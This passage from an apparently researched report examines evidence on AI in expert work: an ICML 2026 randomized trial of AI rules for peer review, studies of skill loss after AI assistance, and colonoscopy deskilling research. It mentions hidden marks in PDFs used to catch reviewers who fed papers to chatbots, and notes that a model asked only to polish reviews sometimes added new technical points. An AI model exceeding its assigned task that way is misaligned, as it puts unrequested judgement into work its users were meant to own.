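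The mammography trials and Agarwal and colleagues' calculation all divide work by case. A program assesses every image, and its score determines who else reads it. Courts mostly divide work by task, so the strongest evidence that changing the division between experts and AI can save work without losing accuracy concerns a different kind of division from the one courts mostly use.

Sorting also suits breast screening better than it would suit benefit appeals. Fewer than 1% of the women screened have cancer, so a program can take many nearly certain cases off radiologists' hands. The outcomes of PIP appeals that reach a hearing are far more evenly divided. A mammogram is also complete when the program scores it, whereas an appeal file lacks what the claimant will say at the hearing. Genn and Thomas's panels allowed the boy's appeal far more often after watching the hearing than on the original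 papers alone. A program that sorted appeals by their files could therefore rate as nearly certain the cases that a hearing would change.

Because such an appeal has no agreed right answer, researchers would have to score an AI tribunal against other people's opinions. Genn and Thomas's panels rejected the appeal by 52% to 48%. If the majority view counts as correct, a program that always rejects this appeal scores 100% and the average panel scores 52%, though the program has no better grounds for its decision than the panels had. A court that adopted the program for consistency would still have to choose between always rejecting the appeal and always allowing it, and no accuracy score can justify that choice.

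People may also care about who decides. Among patients at a breast clinic, 66.1% said they would prefer a radiologist to read their mammogram even if AI were more accurate, according to *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*.

Judges' departures from a rule can have value that a score does not measure. In the car-accident experiment, the designers' answer required the damages cap in 46% of the judges' cases, but the judges applied it in only 31%. Posner and Saran suggest that some of them thought the cap unjust to a badly injured woman. The Kansas Supreme Court struck the cap down in 2019, after the judges had taken part in 2017 and 2018. The court ruled that the cap violated the right to a jury trial, which would not have entitled a judge to avoid it by choosing another state's law, but GPT-5 still received its perfect score for applying a cap that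 the court no longer accepts.

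## The randomized trial of two AI rules in peer review

Most of these experiments gave people a tool and observed what it did to their judgement. In early 2026 the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) compared two rules instead. They put some of the conference's peer reviewers under a total ban on AI and others under a task-level boundary, partly at random. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, report the results, along with those of an anonymous survey held afterwards. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.)

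In computer science, a conference paper counts as a full publication, so reviewers' verdicts affect careers. ICML received 24,661 papers for 2026, nearly four times as many as in 2023, and 17,886 people reviewed them. Reviewers score each paper and advise an area chair, who oversees the reviews of several papers and recommends which to accept. Many reviewers had little choice about serving, because ICML required each submission's authors to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer.

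### A ban and a task-level boundary

The ban prohibited AI at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use AI to understand the paper and related work and to polish their reviews, but reserved judgement and criticism of the paper for the reviewer. ICML's policy gave examples:

| Permitted | Forbidden |
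|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions about the paper | Asking for a summary of the paper |
| Asking about background concepts | Asking for its strengths and weaknesses |
| Finding related work and overlaps with it | Asking for key points or an outline for the review |
| Polishing the finished review | Asking for questions to put to the authors |
| | Asking for the whole review |

The policy also suggested an order of work. The reviewer reads the paper herself and asks the AI about anything unclear. Without the AI, she then writes a summary, the strengths and weaknesses, her overall judgement with three main reasons, and her questions for the authors. She then returns to the AI to polish the text. This is close to a commit-first rule, but the order was only an example, and reviewers did not have to record a judgement before returning to the AI. Under both policies, reviewers had to read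 the whole body of the paper and take responsibility for everything in their reviews.

*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025), a post by the conference's program chairs, explains why they drew the line there. They had surveyed two small samples of past reviewers. About 70% said they were likely to use AI for polishing, and about 40% said they would be hampered without help with writing. The chairs therefore allowed polishing, although they knew this would rule out some ways of detecting violations. Summarising was the next most popular use after the three they permitted, but they prohibited it because they wanted to retain human assessment. They thus based the line partly on principle and partly on what reviewers would accept. The chairs also admitted that they could not realistically enforce some parts of the policy, such as the requirement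 to use only AI services that protect the paper's confidentiality.

### How the organisers assigned the rules

Authors could require the ban for their own paper, and 29.4% of main-track papers had this requirement. Authors who required it and also served as reviewers had to be willing to review under it. Among the reviewers, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred the permissive policy and 49.9% would accept either. Each reviewer then followed a single policy for every paper they reviewed.

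The organisers randomized within these preferences in two ways. First, they switched a random tenth (1,686) of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy to the ban and left the other 15,191 unchanged. Every reviewer of a switched paper worked under the ban. The unchanged papers could have reviewers working under either policy, so the two groups differed less than they would have if all reviewers of the unchanged papers had worked under the permissive policy.

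The organisers also randomized reviewers who would accept either policy and whose assigned papers could all be reviewed under the permissive one, putting 1,008 under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy. For 940 papers, at least one reviewer from each group wrote a review. Kim and colleagues compared the two groups' reviews of the same paper, so differences between papers could not distort the result. Area chairs, who rated the reviews, could not see which policy a reviewer was following, according to ICML's instructions to them.

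### Nearly identical decisions

| | Papers switched to the ban | Papers left under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The choice of policy had almost no effect on decisions, scores or confidence. Given the number of papers, it is unlikely to have changed the acceptance rate by more than about three percentage points in either direction.

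Reviews of papers left under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated these reviews very slightly higher. Length may explain part of the higher rating, because the difference of 0.08 fell to 0.04 once Kim and colleagues adjusted for length. They cite an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, another large AI conference, in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding anything useful.

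Comparing reviews of the same paper gave similar results. Scores differed by 0.002 points and confidence by 0.004, and reviewers under the permissive policy wrote about 5.5% more. This time area chairs rated the two kinds of review equally. But the plausible range for the difference in their ratings runs from about −0.11 to 0.10, which includes the 0.08 found in the first comparison, so the second result doesn't contradict the first.

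In the survey, 76.2% of reviewers who used AI said that it had improved their reviews, and 76.3% said that it had saved them time. The trial gives little support to the belief that AI improved the reviews. It did not measure time, so the only evidence for time savings, probably the benefit reviewers cared about most, is their own estimates.

Averages can also hide changes that offset each other. As with the risk score in Iowa, AI could have changed which papers ICML accepted without changing how many. The trial also can't show whether either policy led to better choices, because no one knows which papers deserved acceptance. Researchers could measure accuracy by planting errors in papers. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment that did this, in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw.

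### Three measures of compliance

The organisers enforced the ban with hidden marks in the papers' PDF files. If a reviewer gave the file to a chatbot, the mark would often leave a recognisable trace in the review. A person then checked every flagged review. The chairs estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at about 1 in 10,000.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports 795 violating reviews by 506 reviewers. Of those reviewers, 398 were serving on behalf of a submission, and ICML rejected the 497 papers concerned. The rejections also punished any co-authors who had not broken a rule. The chairs removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews had been flagged. They acknowledged that the method might catch only some of the most careless uses.

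For a second measure, Kim and colleagues ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial program that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. The third measure was the survey, which 1,486 reviewers and chairs completed in July 2026.

| Measure | Ban | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews flagged through hidden marks | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviews classified as human-written | 52.2% | 37.0% |
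| Reviewers who reported any use of AI | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviewers who reported a forbidden use | 22.5% | 36.5% |

All three measures indicate that people under the ban used less AI, but that some still used it. The estimates of how many did so vary widely.

The hidden marks give the lowest figure because they were designed to avoid false accusations, which meant missing most violations. Roughly 11,000 reviewers worked under the ban. If 22.5% of those not caught broke it, the marks detected about one violator in six.

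The survey's figure is probably too low as well. Only about 7% of reviewers answered, and the researchers excluded everyone the marks had caught. Reviewers with ICML's top award made up 41% of respondents but 25% of all reviewers. Adjusting for this barely changed the results (23.3% under the ban and 35.9% under the permissive policy), but no adjustment can correct for people who broke the rules and ignored the survey. Another 124 reviewers weren't sure which policy they had been under, though the survey came some months after they wrote their reviews.

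The classifier gives the highest figure for AI use under the ban, but it both misses AI use and flags permitted help. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested the classifier on reviews whose origin they knew. It labelled as human-written 74.7% of the reviews that people wrote and AI polished, so it misses many violations of a ban. It also labelled as mixed 11 of 100 reviews written with help only from a grammar checker, and ICML's ban made some allowance for such programs. It made no mistakes on reviews that people wrote without help, but those dated from 2017 or earlier, and it may do worse on current reviews.

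If every reviewer under the permissive policy had used AI in the writing only for polishing, these error rates imply that the classifier should still have labelled about three quarters of the reviews as human-written. It labelled only 37.0% that way, which suggests that many reviewers let AI do more than polish. Some may not have intended to. Saha and colleagues found that a model asked only to polish a review sometimes added new technical points, which the policy forbids.

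The same program would be of little use for enforcing a task-level boundary. It labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI-generated. ICML had about 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy. If all the reviewers had followed that policy and polished their reviews with AI, the program would have wrongly flagged about 1,050 reviews. Hidden marks don't solve this problem, because a trace of AI proves a violation only where the rule forbids AI altogether. ICML told area chairs not to disregard a review on such evidence alone.

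### How much of the difference came from the rule

People who want to use AI tend to choose the policy that allows it. Among reviewers who asked for a policy and received it, the classifier labeled 59.0% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 29.0% under the permissive policy, a gap of 30 percentage points. Among reviewers randomly assigned a policy, the figures were 48.2% and 35.4%. The rule itself therefore accounts for a gap of about 13 points, less than half the gap among reviewers who chose.

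The survey's 22.5% and 36.5% have the same weakness, since most respondents had not been assigned at random, but comparing them is still useful. Under the ban, only 22.5% of reviewers reported using AI for anything, so at most 22.5% used it for a reserved task. Under the task-level boundary, at least 36.5% did. By the reviewers' own reports, then, the ban protected the reserved tasks better, although many people broke it. However, most reviewers under the ban went without help that the other group was free to use.

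Of the 609 reviewers who explained why they had not used AI, 61.7% mentioned complying with the policy. Far fewer mentioned a wish to preserve their own judgement and responsibility (22.2%) or distrust of AI (21.5%).

### Forbidden uses and uses that nobody had addressed

Reviewers under the permissive policy reported these uses beyond the permitted ones:

| Use | Share of reviewers | Under the policy |
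|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming feedback, questions or edge cases | 24.2% | Forbidden |
| Drafting an outline or parts of the review | 16.2% | Forbidden |
| Identifying strengths or weaknesses | 14.8% | Forbidden |
| Checking technical correctness | 40.7% | Not addressed |
| Expanding notes into full text | 22.8% | Not addressed |
| Understanding, evaluating or answering authors' replies | 15.3% | Not addressed |
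| Combining the views of several reviewers | 4.5% | Not addressed |

The most common use outside the permitted list was asking AI whether a proof is correct, which the policy did not mention. A reviewer who asks this may be trying to understand the paper, which is permitted, or may want a verdict on its soundness, which ICML's review form requires reviewers to rate. If the policy had classed this use as judgement, at least 40.7% of reviewers would have broken it.

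Using AI to expand notes is just as hard to classify. Kim and colleagues treat it as unaddressed, while Saha and colleagues count it as a violation of any rule that permits only polishing. In their tests, AI turned a list of key points into a review about four times as long, so most of the words, and perhaps some of the reasoning, came from the AI.

The survey also had no separate option for summaries, which ICML had expressly forbidden. A reviewer who had asked for one would probably have ticked "understanding the paper", which counted as permitted. This is another reason the true share of rule-breakers may be higher than 36.5%.

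Area chairs seem to have been even less sure what they were allowed to do. ICML's instructions prohibit them from using AI "in any form", but Kim and colleagues, who include all four program chairs, write that area chairs received no specific guidance. Of the 160 who answered the survey, 46.9% had used AI in the role, mostly to polish their writing or to combine the views of several reviewers. Because the two accounts of the rule conflict, it is hard to know how many area chairs knowingly broke it.

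### Workload and uncertainty

The survey asked reviewers whether any of their AI use might have been inappropriate. Those who said yes often blamed too many papers, too little time and doubt about what was acceptable. Some said they had relied on AI more than they intended because they were overwhelmed. Others wrote that it was "unclear if certain activity is allowed or should be allowed". Kim and colleagues do not say how many people gave each reason. Breaking such rules is not unusual outside ICML either. In a survey of 48,340 people that Kim and colleagues cite, about half of employees reported using AI against their organisation's policy.

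The two reasons call for different remedies. Worked examples might help a reviewer who doesn't know whether she may ask AI to check a proof, but they won't help one who knows the rule and has three reviews due the next morning. Respondents asked for both clearer guidance and fewer papers each.

A few reviewers described the effect on their own judgement. One felt that the review was not completely theirs, and another may have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". These are single comments, but they describe anchoring. Of the reviewers who used AI, 68.6% said it did not change their sense of owning the review. That figure is only mildly reassuring, because people often don't notice anchoring in themselves.

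### A null effect of the rule and the effect of AI

The trial compared reviewers told to follow different rules, rather than reviewers who did and didn't use AI. Both groups included AI users and non-users, so the difference in scores between the groups would understate any effect of using AI.

The classifier gives a rough estimate of how much the trial diluted any effect of AI use on scores. It classified 58.8% of the reviews of switched papers as human-written, compared with 37.0% for papers left under the permissive policy, so the switch seems to have changed how about 22 in every 100 reviews were written. If using AI makes a reviewer 0.2 points more generous on the six-point scale, the permissive papers would score only 0.22 × 0.2, or about 0.04 points, higher on average. The trial's results do not rule out a difference that small, although an extra 0.2 points from each reviewer could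 decide whether a borderline paper is accepted. The results do rule out a half-point effect, which would have produced a difference of 0.11 points, unless the classifier overstates how much reviewers' behaviour changed.

Area chairs further diluted the contrast between the two policies, since they handled papers under both and nearly half of those surveyed had used AI themselves. The randomization also excluded all reviewers with a firm preference, so it provides little evidence about the people who depend on AI most.

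The result is most useful to an organisation that is choosing between the same two rules and expects similar compliance. It can expect about the same average verdict under either rule. The result doesn't show that letting AI identify a paper's weaknesses is harmless, because the organisers never randomly assigned anyone to do that.

### Ban everything, or judge the reviews

Survey respondents broadly agreed with the limits set by the permissive policy. They were most willing to let AI polish reviews, explain papers and look for related work, and much less willing to let it assess a paper's originality or significance. Many doubted that anyone could enforce these limits. When asked whether their preferred policy would change if reviewers did not fully comply, only 29 of the 723 who answered explicitly said that it would, and they drew opposite conclusions from one another.

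Some favoured a complete ban because they expected any permitted use to expand gradually. One warned that permission "will mentally encourage being lazy". In the survey, more than a third of reviewers under the permissive policy went beyond it, which is consistent with this fear. But the survey covers only one year, so it cannot show that use was spreading, and some of these reviewers might have used AI for the same tasks under a ban. The better argument for a ban is that it is easier to enforce, because the organisers need only prove that a reviewer used AI, not what she used it for.

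Others wanted to permit AI broadly and judge the reviews instead of the tools. They argued that restrictions nobody can enforce "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". "Doing nothing" is an exaggeration, since 497 papers were rejected over violations. But if the marks caught only one violator in six, most violators kept whatever time AI saved them, an advantage that reviewers who obeyed the ban gave up. Many other respondents also wanted conferences to hold reviewers accountable for what they sign, and some proposed that the conference supply a vetted AI tool that logs its use.

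But judging only the reviews would give up ICML's first stated aim, which was to retain human assessment. A review written entirely by AI defeats that aim however good it is. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI now writes better reviews than well-paid human experts by every measure they could construct, so a conference that cared only about the quality of its reviews would have little reason to ask people to write them.

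Kim and colleagues recommend norms, incentives and concrete guidance over strict rules that a conference cannot enforce. Other organisers are still trying to improve their rules. In *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026), the program chairs of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, promised "clearer boundaries" for AI in reviewing. They also lifted their ban on AI-generated text in papers, provided that authors disclose it and take full responsibility for the work.

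## Experiments on skill after working with AI

ICML's trial compared the reviews people wrote under two rules but did not test what the reviewers could do afterwards. A reviewer who has had AI explain papers for a year may find it harder to spot the flaw in a proof alone, even if she has always followed the policy. Similarly, if a judge stays good at assessing credibility by reading files, a rule that gives the reading to AI and reserves credibility for her could make her worse at assessing it each year. Experimenters have tested parts of this by giving people AI, taking it away and measuring how they perform.

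### Three explanations for one low score

Suppose a judge who works with AI summaries does worse than a colleague on a test without them. She may have lost skill or never acquired it, but she may also have tried less hard because reading four hundred pages now feels like a burden.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a measure called the skilling effect, which compares the decisions people make after losing an algorithm's help with those they would have made if they had never had it. The paper treats a negative value as a sign of deskilling, but it can also mean that people learned less than they would have without the algorithm. Suppose two trainees each score 50 on a test, and a year later the one who practised alone scores 70 while the one who used AI scores 60. The effect is −10, though both have improved. If two experienced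 judges start at 70 and only the one who used AI falls to 60, the effect is also −10, but that judge has lost skill. Distinguishing these cases requires testing people before they start using AI as well as after they stop. Effort needs to be measured separately, for example by how often people give up.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio as fast as they could. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code correctly. Everyone then took a quiz without AI in the same session.

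The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). The difference was 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The quiz tested whether people understood the library, could read code that used it and could find faults, but did not ask them to write code. The gap was largest for finding faults. This matters for task-level boundaries because using AI for one task, writing code, left people worse at another, checking it, than if they had written the code themselves. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them, which was probably good practice.

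Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
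| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

People who used the assistant to understand the work scored about as well as those without AI, or better. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant. Those curious enough to ask how the code worked might have done well on the quiz anyway.

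None of the participants knew Trio beforehand, so the experiment measures failure to acquire a skill, not loss of one. More than half had been programming for at least seven years, and the AI group scored lower at every level of experience. Judges with twenty years on the bench were in a similar position when PIP replaced an older benefit and they had to learn new rules.

The pilot studies show how hard it is to stop people from using AI. In one, 35% of participants who were told not to use AI did so anyway. In the next, which had stricter warnings, about 25% did.

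### Giving up on fractions and reading

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured effort more directly. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. Some participants could use GPT-5 on the first problems, and it would give them the answer if they asked. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems unaided. Participants could skip a problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

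| Task | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could pass that test without being able to do fractions. The second experiment tested everyone before AI was available. The gap in solved problems was 6 percentage points, compared with 17 in the first experiment, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

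Skipping more problems can explain at most about half of each gap, even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest is wrong answers, which could come from carelessness or from missing the practice the other group had.

In the second experiment, 61% of AI users said they had mainly asked for answers. Their scores were 11 percentage points lower than on their own pretest, while people without AI did about as well as before. Fifteen minutes is a very short time in which to forget fractions, which most adults learned at school, so the drop may not be a loss of skill even though it looks like one. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel harder by comparison, which would be a change in effort. They did not test anyone later, so the effect might have worn off within hours.

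Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, ran a similar fractions experiment with 704 British adults. They told participants in advance that the test would be unaided, and their AI assistant gave complete answers only when explicitly asked. People who practised with the assistant solved 62% of the test problems, compared with 65% for those who practised alone. The difference could be due to chance, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 6-point drop like the one in the American experiment.

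Some participants also received a short note after each problem about how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. They asked for complete answers less often and solved about 65% of the test problems, compared with 60% for AI users without the notes. They did about as well as people who had never had AI. Awarding more points for using less help had no clear effect on either outcome.

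Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested 124 adults on logic puzzles before, during and after a 20-minute period in which some could exchange a small number of points for a correct hint. Afterwards, those whose hints required the fewest points were as accurate as people who had never had hints, but took 112 seconds per puzzle instead of 92. The test beforehand matters because it showed that they were still faster and more accurate overall than when they began, so they had learned less but had not lost skill. The evidence that they improved less was weak, however. The share of time people spent working alone predicted how much they improved, but the number of hints they requested did not.

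### A mathematics tutor that withholds the answer

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest single experiment that found harm, which involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with ordinary GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and some without AI.

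KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with ordinary GPT-4 solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later test taken without it. The safeguards in a tutor version largely prevented this drop in scores, but students who used it did about as well on the test as those who had practised without AI, despite solving 127% more practice problems.

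This trial concerns failure to acquire skill, because the students were still learning the material. It also shows that judging learning by the work people do with AI is misleading. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought the tutor had more than doubled what students learned. Researchers sometimes make the same mistake. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) criticises a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to measure student learning and reported a large improvement in academic performance.

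### Radiology residents and other reported gains

*Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), a study of radiology residents, has the same problem. Eight residents, who are doctors training as specialists, scored the severity of lung damage from COVID-19 on 150 chest X-rays. They scored 50 without AI, 50 with AI available on request and 50 with the AI's scores always on screen. With AI, they made smaller errors and agreed more with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement rose from 0.67 without AI to 0.81 with its scores always on screen.

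The researchers call this "upskilling", but they never tested the residents without AI after they had used it. The study shows that a good tool makes trainees more accurate while they use it, but not whether their own skill improved, stayed the same or declined. The residents did resist the AI's worst mistakes to some extent, which is useful evidence about automation bias rather than skill.

Other studies in medical training did test people afterwards. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a 2026 review, describes one in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who trained with a computer aid averaged 52 on the test that followed, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. The result is promising but tentative because the study had so few residents. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a 2025 review,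 describes two experiments with medical students. Training with AI helped them identify hip fractures but made no significant difference to how well they read chest X-rays. The chest X-ray group practised on only 15 cases, compared with 100 for the hip fracture group, and used a less accurate program.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, provide the best evidence of a gain that lasts beyond the session. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on an immediate unaided test than those who could not. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that difference could be due to chance, and their unaided essays were slightly better. Some of the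 immediate gain may come from cheating, since it fell to 0.15 standard deviations when the researchers excluded students who admitted breaking the test rules. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later.

Across 14 other experiments with students, Contractor and Reyes found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. For programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found a smaller average effect on learning of 0.14 standard deviations across ten studies, with a plausible range from −0.18 to 0.47. Some of those studies let students use AI during the test.

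The results may differ partly because people used the time AI saved in different ways. The undergraduates had nothing else to finish, and those with AI spent a larger share of their time reading and searching and a smaller share writing. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were trying to finish quickly. A judge with a backlog is more like the programmers, because she will probably spend the saved hour on the next appeal. The tests also differed. The undergraduates had to remember facts about gene editing, while the programmers had to find faults in a program. AI may be better at explaining facts than at replacing the practice needed to find faults.

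### How far the results reach to senior professionals

Two experiments tested work closer to that of judges. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz describes one in which law students used AI to synthesise legal materials, apply rules and revise their analysis. Students who used AI early in the process did better later, even without it.

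The other experiment involved practising patent lawyers. Contractor and Reyes report that Autor and colleagues found that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. Senior lawyers may learn more from a draft because they can tell which parts are good. According to the trial's registration, Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, participants would also receive training in using AI for drafting, so the tool may not account for all of the improvement.

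If that result holds more widely, experience protects people in some circumstances, but it doesn't follow that senior professionals can't lose skills. The experiments that reported the delay before testing tested people within minutes or a week, and a skill built up over twenty years might take months or years to fade. The trials also provide little evidence on the central worry for courts, that handing over a permitted task weakens the skill needed for a different, reserved one. Shen and Tamkin's quiz comes closest, but it tested a skill that was new to all the participants.

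The evidence that experienced people lose skill comes mainly from a disputed study of colonoscopies and from research on pilots' manual flying. Neither randomly assigned professionals to work for years with or without automation. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a better design, in which an organisation introduces a tool to its teams in random order and tests how well they detect errors without it. A tribunal service could do this with AI summaries. Before each hearing centre received the tool, and every few months afterwards, its judges would read a test file unaided and list the contradictions in it. Researchers would plant the contradictions so that they could count how many each judge found. They could not score assessments of credibility this way, because there is never a known right answer. They could also record how long each judge spent on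 the file, to help separate a loss of skill from a loss of patience.

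## Skill loss in medicine, aviation and accounting

Hospitals, airlines and at least one accounting firm automated part of their skilled work without first running an experiment of that kind. The evidence about their staff's skills comes from hospital records, simulator tests, an air crash and the withdrawal of a piece of software.

### Colonoscopies in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems for colonoscopy mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor looks.

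*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. After the system arrived, the examination date determined whether it was on, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after, 1,443 in total. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change.

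| Colonoscopies without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancers found | 6 | 8 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5), and chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. It remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

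The finding about skill comes from comparing the doctors' performance before and after the AI system arrived, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected it. Random assignment only determined which days used AI after the system had arrived, so it can show whether the AI helped on the day. (The detection rate was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance.) Some later accounts treat the study as a randomized experiment, including *Brainrot* (2026), which describes random assignment and concludes that AI substantially reduced the doctors' ability.

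### Rival explanations for the drop

The number of patients rose sharply after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, because the centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The study includes 795 colonoscopies from before the AI arrived and 1,382 from afterwards, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that doctors might have found less because they were busier or more tired. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel.

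The results from the AI days give this explanation some support. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in fewer patients (25.3%) than they had found without it a few months earlier (28.4%). If the doctors had only lost unaided skill, the tool should have made up for much of the loss, so the drop is easier to explain if they were hurrying or the new patients had fewer adenomas. This difference, too, could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues conclude from the same figures that if exposure to AI makes doctors worse without it, earlier trials that compared AI days with non-AI days may have exaggerated how much AI helps.

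The drop was also uneven. The five women among the endoscopists went from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 men from 25.2% to 22.4%, so the five women account for about two thirds of it. The centres that started with the highest rates fell furthest. The best detectors may have had the most skill to lose, but Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period gives way to an ordinary one. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist, told GI & Hepatology News that his own rate might vary by eight points or more by chance over so few procedures. Such variation is a good reason not to read much into any one doctor's figures, but it is a weaker explanation for a drop across all 19.

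*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a further objection, that the study's other measures did not decline significantly, which would be surprising if skill had really been lost. This objection is weaker than it sounds. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, the same proportion as the detection rate, but the study was too small to exclude chance. Advanced adenomas did not fall, but they are so rare that the result is also consistent with a drop of nearly half.

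Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. In a letter on the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call such a change skill reallocation. Once a tool reliably spots growths, doctors spend less effort on spotting them and more on other things, such as making sure that the camera sees the whole lining of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues regard this as harmless unless the hospital fails to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

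### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

If the Polish doctors had only changed their habits, their detection rate should recover once the AI is permanently removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues tested this at three Norwegian clinics (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

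| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after AI than before it. Of the experienced doctors, three improved and three declined. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the doctors in Poland were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work. (Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies.)

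The Norwegian result is reassuring but does not rule out skill loss. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, so a year or more of extra practice could have hidden a loss. For the experienced group, the plausible range allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. If AI mainly makes doctors careless about very small growths, a measure that counts only growths of five millimetres or more would miss it.

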